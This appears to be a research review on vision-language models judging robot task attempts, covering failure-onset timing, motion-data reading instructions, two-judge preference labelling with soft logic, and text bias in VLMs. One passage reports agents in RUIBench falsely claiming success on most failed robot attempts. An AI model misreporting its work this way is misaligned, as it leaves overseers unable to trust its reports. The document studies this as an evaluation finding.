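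The choice of frames mattered surprisingly little for timing. With frames chosen from video motion, the judge still timed 66.50 percent of failures correctly, more than twice the score without sensors, so most of the sensors' contribution to timing came through the narratives. Choosing frames from sensor data helped more with identifying the failure type. That score rose by 8 points over the video-based choice, presumably because the judge saw the objects at more informative moments.

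This also helps explain KITE's poor score. KITE chooses frames from video motion too, but its text includes no measured gripper or hand movement.

### Alarms during the attempt

Many robots already run software that raises an alarm when something seems wrong, and the time of the first alarm might serve as an estimate of when the failure began. Dong and colleagues tried this with four detectors that process images as they arrive. One was built on *RynnValue* (2026), a model that estimates the time left until a task is complete, and raised an alarm when that estimate worsened. Two flagged scenes that looked unusual compared with successful runs. The fourth was a small network trained on FailTime's own onset labels.

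The first three placed at most 1.7 percent of failures within half a second of the onset, and the fourth placed 19 percent. The two detectors of unusual scenes tended to fire early, while the RynnValue detector tended to fire late. Correcting each detector for its typical delay barely helped, because the errors varied by several seconds from one attempt to the next.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because an alarm has to sound before anyone knows whether the robot will recover. ProTracer has the advantage of analyzing the attempt afterwards, though by then it is too late to prevent a failure such as a spill.

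### Other models and learned lessons

ProTracer's advantage also held with models other than Gemini. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna, and all three had lower average onset errors with ProTracer's segments and narratives than with regular video frames and raw readings.

The method also has an optional learning step, which uses labelled attempts without changing the model's weights. The VLM judges an attempt, sees the correct answer and writes a lesson for future prompts. The software keeps the lesson only if it corrects the model's answer on a second try at the same attempt. Lessons cover, for example, the boundary between two failure types, or what to do when sensor data and images seem to conflict.

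With lessons from 50 attempts, the onset score rose from 71.18 to 77.34 percent. It reached 73.65 percent with lessons from 25 attempts and 75.62 percent with lessons from 100, so more examples don't always help. The same lessons also improved the other three models, and the weaker ones gained most.

### Long recordings are much harder

The 100 long attempts consist of 57 failures and 43 successes. One attempt changes the detection score by 1 percentage point. It changes the onset or failure-type score by 1.75 points, because those scores cover only the failures. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence.

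The strongest baseline is Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Graesser and Xu (2026) describe it in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* as a model for reasoning about physical scenes, including judging from several camera angles whether a task has succeeded.

| Judge, long attempts | Onset within 0.5 s (%) | Mean onset error (s) | Success or failure correct (%) | Failure type correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
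| KITE, using Gemini | 1.75 | 12.26 | 75 | 31.58 |
| ViFailback-8B | 5.26 | 14.20 | 68 | 12.28 |
| Gemini, video only | 8.77 | 10.22 | 67 | 38.60 |
| Gemini, video and raw readings | 24.56 | 10.11 | 68 | 38.60 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, video only | 14.91 | 6.50 | 88 | 37.72 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6, video and raw readings | 17.54 | 5.82 | 83 | 40.35 |
| ProTracer | 40.35 | 4.06 | 87 | 57.89 |
| ProTracer with learned lessons | 45.61 | 3.27 | 88 | 59.65 |

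ViFailback-8B's score for finding when a failure began fell from 46 percent to 5 percent, so its training transferred poorly to longer tasks and new scenes. ProTracer held up best, but even with its lessons, it failed to place the onset within the half-second limit for more than half of the failures.

On the longer attempts, ProTracer raised Gemini's detection score from 67 to 87 percent. This was a much larger gain than on the short attempts, where detection had little room to improve. But Robotics-ER 1.6 reached 88 percent from video alone, so a judge can score this well without measured motion.

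Newer video models may also be better at timing. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the successor to Robotics-ER 1.6 finds key moments in video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Their example is finding the right moment to stop pouring coffee, which is probably easier than working out unaided what went wrong and when it began. FailTime's published results don't include this model.

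Raw readings helped much less on the long attempts than on the short ones. With them, Gemini located the time of 14 of the 57 failures to within half a second, up from 5 without them, but its average error barely changed, so many of its other answers must still have been far off. Its failure-type score stayed at 38.60 percent, and its detection score rose by one attempt.

For Robotics-ER 1.6, the added file may even have made results worse. Detection fell from 88 to 83 percent, though a difference of five attempts out of 100 could be chance, and the score for its advice on avoiding the failure fell from 34.78 to 26.45. Both models got little from the robot's own measurements, while ProTracer, with the same kind of measurements and the same Gemini model, identified the type of 33 failures instead of 22.

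## Why can a model be given the decisive joint data and still misread it?

On FailTime's long attempts, giving two Gemini models the robot's readings helped them little. Robotics-ER 1.6's training included robot sensor data, as Dong and colleagues point out, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain this. Either the readings didn't settle the question, or the models couldn't find the part that did. A June 2026 study of exploratory manipulation helps separate these explanations, because the robot's motion data in its recordings contains the answer.

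Exploratory manipulation means finding out how an object works by trying it. For example, a robot pulls a drawer that won't open, then turns the lock and pulls again, and the drawer opens. In the study, a VLM had to use recordings like this to identify the shortest sequence of actions that would have worked, which here is "unlock, pull". The failed first pull shows that unlocking was necessary, even though it isn't part of the answer.

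### Five objects that hide how they open

The study used three simulated tasks and two on real robots:

| Task | Answers offered to the model | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pull; turn knob clockwise and pull; turn knob counter-clockwise and pull | 42 together with the lamp |
| Lamp | Push switch; rotate it clockwise; rotate it counter-clockwise | See safe |
| Door | Turn handle clockwise and pull; turn it counter-clockwise and pull | 21 |
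| Bottle (real) | Lift cap; rotate cap and lift | 15 |
| Cabinet (real) | Pull drawer; unlock and pull | 15 |

The simulated objects come from *AdaManip* (2025), a collection built so that a robot can't work out the mechanism by looking. The software randomly picks which way a knob turns, and a locked safe looks the same as an unlocked one. The robot has to try one action and switch to another if the first fails.

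In hindsight, the motion data shows which way the knob had to turn. The gripper holds the knob, so the hand turns with it. Every recording ends in success, so the last turn before the door opened must have been in the right direction. For the cabinet, the gripper readings show when the robot was holding something. A closed gripper moving in a straight line is pulling the drawer, and one that rotates on the spot is turning the lock.

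A video shows the same movements, but models are bad at interpreting rotation. In *CycliST* (2025), video models were right at most about half the time when asked whether an object was circling clockwise or counter-clockwise. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that 12 models could tell whether an object had turned between two pictures 87.8 percent of the time on average, but could not tell how far it had turned.

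The study calls its motion data proprioception, but its prompt describes the numbers as action commands. Each row gives the commanded position and orientation of the hand, plus a gripper value on some tasks. A command can differ from what the arm did, particularly when the arm is pulling on something locked. The orientation takes up six numbers, which in the usual scheme are the directions of two of the hand's axes, so no column directly gives the angle of the knob.

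### Adding video to motion data

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) announced in April, and HY-Embodied-0.5-X. The second model belongs to the family in *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), which its developers built for robots and other physical agents. Each received the video, the motion data, or both. GPT-5.5's results were:

| Input to GPT-5.5 | All tasks (of 93) | Bottle (of 15) | Other four tasks (of 78) |
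|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 36 | – | – |
| Motion data | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Both | 49 | 5 | 44 |

GPT-5.5 with video did no better than random guessing, which would get 39 or 40 answers right. Motion data led to about ten more correct answers than guessing, and adding video to it brought no overall improvement.

On the bottle, adding video lowered the score from 8 to 5 out of 15 recordings, which could easily be chance. The video may also have misled the model, because a round cap looks much the same after it has turned, and the prompt for the combined input instructed the model to use video as its main evidence.

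HY-Embodied-0.5-X's answers on the door show more clearly what went wrong:

| What the robot did before the door opened | Recordings | Right with video | Right with motion data | Right with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned counter-clockwise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Turned clockwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tried counter-clockwise, then clockwise | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tried clockwise, then counter-clockwise | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
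| Total | 21 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The model scored the same with video as with motion data in every row, although the two inputs have almost nothing in common. If each wrong answer was the other option, the model chose "counter-clockwise" in 15 of 21 cases whether it was given video, motion data, or both. The researchers conclude that, with either input alone, the model fell back on a preference it would have had without seeing the recording. With both inputs, it got all three simple cases right but only 8 of the 18 in which the robot changed direction.

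These baselines might have scored higher with more neutral prompts. The prompts warned that the motion data could be noisy and told the model not to rely strongly on the gripper to divide an attempt into phases. When the model had only motion data, the prompt also told it to prefer the simpler answer if the evidence was subtle. For the bottle, the simpler answer is "lift cap", which is wrong whenever the robot had to rotate the cap first.

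### One more line in the prompt

To correct the misreading, the researchers used a distilled reading instruction, a short text that explains where in the recording to look and what the value there means. A coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) wrote the instruction after examining labelled training recordings for one task. The agent ran only during this preparation, not for each verdict. The researchers then added the instruction to the VLM's prompt, leaving the recording and the model's weights unchanged.

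With these instructions, GPT-5.5 answered 91 of the 93 questions correctly, up from 50 with its best raw input. The recordings were the same, so missing information can't have caused most of its earlier errors.

The instruction for the safe begins, in the study's summary, "Read the sign of the change in the pitch component". Pitch is one of the three angles that describe the hand's orientation, and the change runs from the start of the recording to the end. A positive change means that the knob had to turn counter-clockwise, and a negative one means clockwise. Here are some invented readings:

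| Time (s) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand pitch (°) | 2 | 17 | 17 | −28 | −28 |

The hand first turns 15 degrees counter-clockwise and stops because the knob is blocked. It then turns back and continues clockwise until the safe unlocks. The net change is −28 − 2 = −30 degrees, so the answer is "turn the knob clockwise, then pull". A model that used only the first movement would choose the opposite direction.

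The door's instruction also includes a check for whether the pitch peaked between the start and the end, as it did here at 17 degrees. Such a peak means the robot tried one direction and then the other.

The cabinet needs more steps. Its instruction is to keep only the stretches in which the gripper is closed, and compare the hand's typical pose in each. A difference of about 30 degrees, or of 3 to 5 centimetres, marks a different kind of action. The movement within each stretch then identifies the action:

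| Gripper closed (s) | Movement of the hand | Rotation of the hand | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 3 cm in a straight line | 1° | Pull drawer |
| 7–10 | 0.4 cm | 70° about one axis | Open lock |
| 13–16 | 18 cm in a straight line | 2° | Pull drawer |

The lock was opened between two pulls, so under the instruction, opening it counts as the step that made the second pull work, and the answer is "unlock, pull". The instruction is now a small program written in English rather than a one-line hint, and it uses the gripper in exactly the way the standard prompt warned against.

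ProTracer's written lessons work on a similar principle, but they raised its onset score by only about six points, perhaps because its judge already received narratives instead of raw numbers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to judges of AI agents. Its software rewrites the judge's grading rules and scores each version by how well the verdicts match known outcomes. The known outcomes matter because earlier research found that a model correcting itself without outside feedback can get worse.

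### What happens when an attempt fails?

The reading instructions rely heavily on every recording having ended in success. Suppose a robot turns the safe's knob 30 degrees clockwise, pulls, fails and gives up. The change in pitch is still negative, so a judge following the instructions would still answer "clockwise", although counter-clockwise may have been the correct direction. The judge would first need to establish that the safe had opened.

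All five tasks were short, with one arm on a fixed base handling one object. The recordings came from scripted simulations or from people steering the robot, so they were cleaner than the attempts of a half-trained policy. The researchers also acknowledge that all the useful cues were in the motion data, and that they didn't cover tasks where success must be judged mainly from the images. The mug attempt is such a task, because no rule about the hand's movement can show that the mug is lying on its side.

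The result of 91 out of 93 is therefore strong evidence about reading motion data when there is a simple rule and labelled examples to find it with. It isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would judge a robot's success correctly.

### The same gap with newer models

GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, but newer ones have shown a similar weakness. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) put one or two faults into the software of a simulated wheeled robot and asked models to name the cause without seeing the code. Each model received a list of possible causes and a set of measurements. Dan's software chose the measurements so that only the true cause, or causes that no available test could tell apart from it, would produce all of them.

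| Model | Right with measurements only (of 94) | Right when also shown what each cause would produce (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 89 |

In one case, the faulty robot took 22 seconds to finish its route, while a robot whose only fault was steering set too weak would take 20. This difference rules out weak steering as the only fault, but a judge has to know the 20-second figure to see it. The models couldn't supply such figures themselves. When Opus first wrote down its predictions for every cause, it got 40 right instead of 38.

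The low scores come mostly from the 50 tasks with two faults, where no model got more than 5 right. On the 44 tasks with one fault, Opus got 35 right and Haiku 27. The prompt never mentioned that a cause could consist of two faults, so a preference for simple answers may explain part of the gap. The help was also much stronger than a reading instruction, because it included the simulator's output for every cause. With that output, the task is only to find the matching row, and an ordinary text comparison solves all 94 tasks.

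A model can even represent the correct answer internally but fail to use it. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the video model LLaVA-Video on clips of a simple shape moving left, right, up or down. The model chose the correct direction 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. But a simple classifier could recover the direction with 99.8 percent accuracy from the model's image features, and with about 95 percent accuracy from the internal state that produces the answer. After training on such clips, the model answered 99.7 percent of new ones correctly, though it did less well with realistic objects and backgrounds. The exploratory-manipulation study didn't examine its models' internals in this way, so GPT-5.5 could have failed either to take in the numbers correctly or to use them.

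*RUIBench* (2026) shows the problem in agents that control a robot and then report whether they have finished. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 percent. On 23 tasks, a fresh judge saw only the final frames that the agents had received. It caught 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. Codex and its judge used the same underlying model, so missing images or a weaker model can't explain most of Codex's false claims.

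### Does the reader have to be a language model?

The strongest objection to the reading instructions is that ordinary code can use them too. A logistic regression, a simple formula that turns weighted numbers into a probability, was fitted to the features that the instructions named, such as the change in pitch, and answered all 63 simulated test questions correctly. A coding agent given only the instructions also wrote a working classifier at the first attempt. On the simulated tests, these programs matched the VLM.

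So once labelled examples have revealed the right feature, the VLM may be unnecessary. A formula takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can check it line by line. In the instruction's favour, the regression started from features that the coding agent had already found, and finding them was presumably the hard part. A VLM could also combine the reading with what it sees in the frames, but there was little need for that in these five tasks.

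A middle course is to let the language model write code for each new question. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, compared this with reading the numbers directly, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 40.1 percent:

| Model | Numbers in the prompt (%) | Code only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
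| qwen3-next-80b | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 |

Both models did best when they could see the numbers and calculate with them. The first column somewhat understates gpt-oss-120b's performance, because a length limit cut off 26.8 percent of its answers there, compared with 4.2 percent for code only.

With numbers alone, the models also mostly failed because they lacked a workable method, which a reading instruction supplies, whereas with code they often ran a sensible test and then misinterpreted the result. On a second test, reading the numbers directly worked best for finding abrupt changes, and a gripper opening in mid-carry is one such change.

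Code does best when a calculation can define the answer. In *TimeThink* (2026), an older 32-billion-parameter model with a Python interpreter scored 83.7 on simple synthetic questions, while a model trained to read time series without tools scored 72.8. On questions about real sensors, the model with Python scored 25.8 and the time-series model scored 35.5.

Robot tasks show the same division. *RUIBench* compares its own fixed checks, which use robot readings and camera measurements, with 149 labels that people had verified. The checks agreed with 97.3 percent of the grasp labels but only 80.0 percent of the placement labels. A grasp can be checked largely from the gripper, whereas a placement depends on where the object ended up.

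A poorly chosen rule can be much worse than that. In Bedi's simulation, the robot used a simple success check based only on its own joint data. Of the 500 cube transfers that passed this check, 238 had failed, as had 159 of the 500 peg insertions that passed. Bedi had deliberately disturbed the objects to provoke failures. Bedi's trained classifiers caught nearly all of the failed transfers from joint data alone, so the data contained evidence of failure that the robot's check missed.

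## Should one model see everything, or should separate judges be combined?

In the exploratory-manipulation study, *When Video Misreads* (Ge, Jia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 gained nothing overall from having the video in the same prompt as the motion data. On the safe task, HY-Embodied-0.5-X was right in 7 of 21 recordings with video alone, 8 with motion data alone, and 1 with both. Random guessing would do that badly about twice in a thousand tries, so either the combined prompt systematically misled the model or its answers hit their length limit.

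In early combination, or early fusion, one model receives all the inputs in one prompt. In late combination, one judge sees only the images, another reads only the state data, and a separate step merges their verdicts.

Combining the sources early lets a model use one to interpret the other. In the mug attempt, an image judge with ten frames might date the failure to 9.3 seconds, when the mug is already on its side. A state judge has data showing the gripper closing at 4.2 seconds and opening at 8.6, and could easily place the failure at the grasp, 4.2. If the merging step has to choose between those two times, it can't return the right answer, 8.6. A model with both sources can use the frames to tell that the mug fell and the state data to find when the gripper released it.

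Combining the verdicts of separate judges keeps each prompt shorter and prevents a misleading line of text from influencing the image judge. An engineer can also test each judge separately and see which one caused a wrong verdict. But the gain in accuracy depends on how disagreements are settled. Suppose two judges each assess 70 percent of pairs correctly, always choose A or B, and make independent mistakes. Both are right 49 percent of the time, both are wrong 9 percent, and they disagree in the remaining 42 percent. Settling the disagreements by coin toss gives 70 percent accuracy, no better than one judge, while settling them perfectly gives 91 percent.

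### Four pairs of door-opening attempts

PRIMT, which Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, is the main experiment on this choice for robot preferences. It trains simulated robots from preference labels, with GPT-4o replacing the human rater. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues said this kind of training takes about 10,000 human comparisons, or 84 hours.

PRIMT's state judge reads lists of numbers, including the position of the robot's hand, the gripper state and the object's coordinates. The image judge receives keyframes, roughly 10 to 20 per attempt on the door task. Software selects these by searching the state and action data for moments when the robot almost stops, changes its motion abruptly or enters a new phase, and it adds the first and last frames. The image judge therefore benefits from the state and action data without seeing the numbers.

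To explain why they wanted two judges, Wang and colleagues show four pairs of attempts at opening a door. They consider attempt A better in all four:

| Difference between the attempts | Image judge | State judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail, but in A the hand moves steadily towards the handle | Undecided | Prefers A |
| Both succeed, but in B the hand hesitates and drifts back slightly | Misses the difference | Prefers A |
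| In B the gripper touches the hinge side instead of the handle | Prefers A | No preference |
| Only A opens the door | Prefers A | Rates both as successful |

The first two rows show why a few frames may not be enough. Two failed attempts may end in nearly the same image, and a short hesitation can fall between keyframes. Whether that hesitation makes B worse is partly a matter of taste, because the instruction was only to open the door.

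The last row is more surprising because the handle moves when the door opens, so the object coordinates should have shown the difference. GPT-4o apparently misread the coordinates, which a line of code could have compared.

These examples illustrate possible mistakes but don't show how common they are. The paper also doesn't report GPT-4o's answers for these four pairs when one prompt contains both the keyframes and the numbers.

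### Asking each judge several times

PRIMT asks each judge about the same pair several times, randomly changing which attempt comes first. Each answer contains an analysis, a label (A, B or undecided) and a confidence from 0 to 1. The most frequent label becomes that judge's verdict. If a judge favours whichever attempt comes first, its labels will change with the order and its votes will split.

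The judge's overall confidence combines what the model states with how consistently it answers:

C = α × (average stated confidence of the answers with the winning label) + (1 − α) × (share of answers with that label)

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the image judge answers five times, picking A four times, with an average stated confidence of 0.8, and B once. The share of answers for A is also 0.8, so the judge's overall confidence in A is C = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the state judge picks B in three of its five answers, with an average stated confidence of 0.6, its overall confidence in B is 0.6.

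Asking a judge the same question several times can reveal inconsistent answers, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. If a state judge misreads the door's coordinates the same way in all five answers, it will be rated fully consistent despite being wrong.

### Rules that can be partly true

When the two judges disagree, PRIMT settles the matter with probabilistic soft logic. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) set out this method in a paper on combining logical rules with uncertain evidence. In ordinary logic a statement is true or false, whereas here it has a value between 0 and 1. The basic operations become arithmetic:

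- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)

The conclusion of an if-then rule should be at least as true as its condition. If it isn't, the rule adds a penalty:

penalty = weight × max(0, condition − conclusion)^p

The exponent p is 1 for a linear penalty or 2 for a squared one. The software searches for the conclusions with the lowest total penalty.

PRIMT uses four rules:

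| Rule | If | Then the final label should be |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both judges chose the same label AND at least one is confident | That label |
| Conflict, image side | The judges disagree AND the image judge is confident AND the attempts look different | The image judge's label |
| Conflict, state side | The judges disagree AND the state judge is confident AND the attempts move differently | The state judge's label |
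| Indecision | Neither judge is confident | Undecided |

PRIMT measures how different two attempts look by using CLIP to turn each keyframe into a vector, then calculating the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors. This distance is roughly how far one set would have to move to match the other.

For motion, PRIMT compares how jerky the two attempts are. It calculates x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1) at each step, where x contains the robot's state and action, and averages the size of the result. For a value that rises steadily from 1 to 2 to 3, the result is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. If the value stops at 2, the result is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which counts as a jerk of size 1. The temporal difference is the gap between the two averages.

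A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−d), then converts each difference d to a value below 1.

### One conflict worked by hand

Suppose the image judge prefers A with confidence 0.8, and the visual difference is 0.8. The state judge prefers B with confidence 0.6, and the temporal difference is 0.55.

Each conflict rule has four conditions when written out in full: the judges disagree, this judge chose this label, it is confident, and the relevant difference is high. The first two are simply true, so they count as 1. Joining four conditions with AND means adding their values and subtracting 3:

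- Image rule, for A: 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 3 = 0.60
- State rule, for B: 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.55 − 3 = 0.15

The agreement rule has no effect because the judges disagree. The indecision rule gives 0.2 + 0.4 − 1, which is below zero, so it has no effect either.

If the final answer must be a single label, choosing A satisfies the image rule and leaves the state rule short by 0.15. Choosing B leaves the image rule short by 0.60, and choosing "undecided" leaves both short, for a total of 0.75. With equal weights and linear penalties, A is the best choice. The state rule would need more than four times the image rule's weight for B to be better.

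PRIMT's printed formula is looser, because it only requires the values for A, B and "undecided" to add up to 1. A still wins here, since its value must be at least 0.60 to avoid a penalty. But if the two rules had strengths of 0.40 and 0.35, the software could return either 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, or 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, without penalty, so the formula wouldn't determine the winner.

Bach and colleagues describe a related problem with strong evidence on both sides. If one rule calls for a value of at least 0.9 and a competing rule for at least 0.6, linear penalties allow any split from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6, so the weaker side can get the higher value. Squared penalties have one best answer, 0.65 and 0.35. PRIMT's description allows both kinds of penalty.

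The paper's expansion of the image rule subtracts 3 but leaves out the condition that the judges disagree. Only three values remain, and their sum can't exceed 3, so the rule as printed could never have any effect. This is probably a writing error, since the main text gives all four conditions.

### Differences that never fall below one half

The sigmoid causes a more important problem. Neither difference can be negative, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so two attempts with identical keyframes get a visual difference of 0.5 instead of 0. The appendix describes no step that corrects this. The temporal difference of 0.55 in the worked example is close to the lowest possible value, though it may look moderate.

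This minimum can change a verdict. Suppose the image judge prefers A with confidence 0.9, although the keyframes are identical. The state judge prefers B with confidence 0.6, and the temporal difference is 0.75. The rules' strengths are 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so A wins if the software must choose one label. If the differences were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the visual difference would be 0 and the temporal difference 0.5. The strengths would then be 0 for A and 0.10 for B, so B would win.

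The scale of the raw measurements matters too. If two smooth attempts have average jerks of 0.02 and 0.05, the second is 2.5 times as jerky, but the sigmoid of the gap is only about 0.51. On tasks with small movements, the temporal difference might hardly vary, so the state judge's side of the conflict would depend almost entirely on its confidence.

The indecision rule will rarely have any effect. Its strength is 1 minus the sum of the two judges' confidences, so it has an effect only when that sum is below 1. Even if each judge's five answers split three to two, the formula gives each judge 0.3 for consistency, so the average stated confidence would have to be below 0.4.

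### When is each judge reliable?

The conflict rules depend on the image judge being more reliable when two attempts look different, and the state judge being more reliable when their movements differ. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of attempts at pressing a button, using labels from human experts. They sorted the pairs into 20 groups by visual difference and measured the image judge's accuracy in each group, then regrouped the pairs by temporal difference and measured the state judge's accuracy. Each judge's accuracy generally rose with the corresponding difference. The paper shows the results only as charts, and with an average of ten pairs per group, one answer can change a group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

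The result is plausible but only partly supports the rules, because pairs that differ a lot may be easier for any judge. Trusting the image judge in a conflict would be justified only if it beats the state judge on pairs with a large visual difference. The published analysis tests each judge only against its own measure.

The measures may also miss what matters for a verdict. A mug takes up few pixels in a wide camera view, so two attempts that differ only in whether it ends up on its side could get a low visual difference. PRIMT would then give less weight to the image judge, even though images may be the only evidence that distinguishes the attempts. The temporal measure has a similar weakness, since a hand can move just as smoothly away from a door handle as towards it.

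### Results on eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, with five runs per method. Six tasks involved handling objects: pressing a button, opening a door, sweeping an object into a target area, picking up an object, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. In the other two, a one-legged robot had to stand and a two-legged robot had to walk. The researchers compared PRIMT with methods that used GPT-4o labels from images alone or from state text alone. Each of these methods received the same inputs and prompt as the corresponding PRIMT judge.

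PRIMT did better than every other method that used AI labels. The table shows the relative gains in final performance, measured by success rate for object handling and by total reward for standing and walking:

| PRIMT compared with | Button, door, sweeping | Picking, stacking, peg | Standing, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F (images) | +95% | +117% | +68% |
| RL-SaLLM-F (state text) | +32% | +109% | +19% |

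PRIMT also performed nearly as well as PrefGT, which takes its labels directly from the simulator's reward, and beat it on sweeping and peg insertion. Those two wins are more likely to come from PRIMT's other components, or from chance, than from better labels, because the paper measures label accuracy by agreement with PrefGT.

In preliminary tests on a harder task with two arms, PRIMT reached a final success rate of 64 percent, compared with 33 percent for RL-VLM-F and 78 percent for PrefGT. On a real robot, PRIMT policies trained in simulation lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10. Policies from PrefCLM, which has language models write scoring functions, lifted a block in 4 trials and stacked one in 2. The AI judges labelled only simulated attempts, so these trials don't show how well the judges would assess real recordings.

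An ablation on door opening and object picking gives the best evidence for the merging rules. Wang and colleagues replaced the rules with simply choosing the more confident judge, and performance dropped sharply. They kept everything else the same, including both judges and their repeated answers. The two versions can differ only in how they settle disagreements and very uncertain cases, so those cases must have mattered a great deal.

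Suppose the image judge prefers A with confidence 0.8 but the visual difference is only 0.55, while the state judge prefers B with confidence 0.7 and the temporal difference is 0.9. The simple method chooses A. Under PRIMT's rules, A has a strength of 0.35 and B has 0.60, so B wins. Accounting for how much the attempts differ evidently helped on these two tasks, despite the flaws in how PRIMT measures that difference. Removing the repeated queries and their confidence formula also reduced performance, but by less.

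PRIMT's labels were more accurate than those of RL-VLM-F and of the versions of PRIMT without repeated queries or merging rules. PRIMT also returned fewer undecided labels than RL-VLM-F. The paper reports label accuracy only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

### Why did the single prompt do badly?

Wang and colleagues built a baseline called PrefMul to represent early combination. It gives GPT-4o the keyframes and state text of both attempts in one prompt, with the same instructions PRIMT uses. PrefMul performed poorly across the tasks, though the paper reports only learning curves for this comparison, not final scores.

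They say the combined input overwhelmed the model, but they didn't test this explanation. With 10 to 20 keyframes per attempt, a single prompt could contain 40 images as well as the numbers. They could have tried fewer frames or a shorter state record to see whether PrefMul improved. Text bias is another possible cause, since *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that VLMs tend to rely on text when images contradict it.

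PrefMul also lacks several other parts of PRIMT. The description of PrefMul mentions no repeated queries, so unsteady answers may have hurt it more. It also has no synthetic trajectories, which PRIMT uses in two ways:

- Before training, a language model writes programs that generate 200 varied attempts. These give the judges something more useful to compare than two random failures.
- During training, a language model makes small changes to preferred attempts, such as adding a pause before a grasp, so that they become worse. An extra training penalty then teaches the reward network that the changed steps caused the difference.

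These additions had a large effect. Wang and colleagues compared the rewards learned by each method with the simulator's true rewards, using R². An R² of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that:

| Task | PRIMT | PRIMT without altered attempts | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressing | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Door opening | 0.64 | 0.15 | −4.72 |
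| Object picking | 0.84 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Cube stacking | 0.78 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Peg insertion | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Without the altered attempts, PRIMT still had its two judges and merging rules, but on cube stacking and peg insertion its learned reward matched the true reward less well than that of RL-VLM-F, which uses only images. RL-VLM-F also has a different kind of reward network, so the gap may not come from the labels alone. Still, separate judges alone can't explain PRIMT's advantage over PrefMul.

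The label-accuracy chart doesn't include PrefMul, so it's possible that the single prompt produced reasonable labels and that its robots learned poorly because they lacked the extra trajectories. A version of PRIMT that kept those trajectories but took its labels from a single combined prompt would have tested this directly.

All the main results also depend on GPT-4o. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, PRIMT's performance fell by 16 to 26 percent. Wang and colleagues tested no stronger model, so their results can't show whether newer ones would still have trouble with a combined prompt.

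### What later combined judges achieved

Newer models can benefit from seeing images and state data together. ProTracer, which combines evidence from both in its final prompt, identified the time of 71 percent of FailTime's short failures to within half a second.

In the ablation by Dong and colleagues, the version without sensors dated 31 percent of failures correctly, and the version without images dated 24 percent correctly. Late combination would therefore have been limited to roughly 55 percent at most, even if the merging step always picked the right answer when either version had it. The model dated at least 16 percent of the failures correctly only when it had both sources. A merging step could exceed the limit only by constructing a correct time from two wrong ones.

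This doesn't contradict PRIMT's results, because the tasks differ. A preference judgment has only three possible answers, so there is a good chance that at least one of two judges has the right one. A failure can begin at any moment, and finding that moment may require linking an event in the sensor data to its consequence in a camera frame. Combining separate judges' answers is reasonable for preferences if each judge is good on its own, but it is poorly suited to finding when a failure began or explaining it.

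Combining separate judges wouldn't have helped much in the exploratory-manipulation study either. GPT-5.5's video verdicts were no better than guesses, so merging them with its motion-data verdicts would mostly have added noise. The reading instructions from Ge and colleagues solved most of the problem with a single judge.

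## When the picture and the text disagree, which does the model believe?

Suppose the last frame of the mug attempt clearly shows the mug on its side, but the event log reads "mug upright on tray". PRIMT would resolve this conflict with explicit rules outside the model, whereas a judge that receives everything in one prompt resolves it internally, with no written rule. State data usually reaches a judge as text, so if models generally favour text over images, one wrong log line could override a correct picture.

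The evidence on this comes from general tests of VLMs, none of which used robot recordings. Researchers gave models photographs, charts or web pages together with captions, reports or documents that contradicted them. Most of the models were fairly small open ones. The results suggest what could go wrong when a model judges robot behaviour, but not how often.

### Two meanings of text dominance

Researchers use "text dominance" for two different things, and a model can show either one without the other. In the internal sense, the model gives each piece of text more attention than each piece of the image while writing its answer. In the behavioural sense, the model gives the answer the text supports when the image supports a different one.

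A model processes its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and small patches in a picture. For every token it writes, the model gives each earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. It repeats this in each of its layers, and every layer has several attention heads with their own weights.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define an index that compares the average text token with the average token of another input:

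index = (A_T / N_T) / (A_O / N_O)

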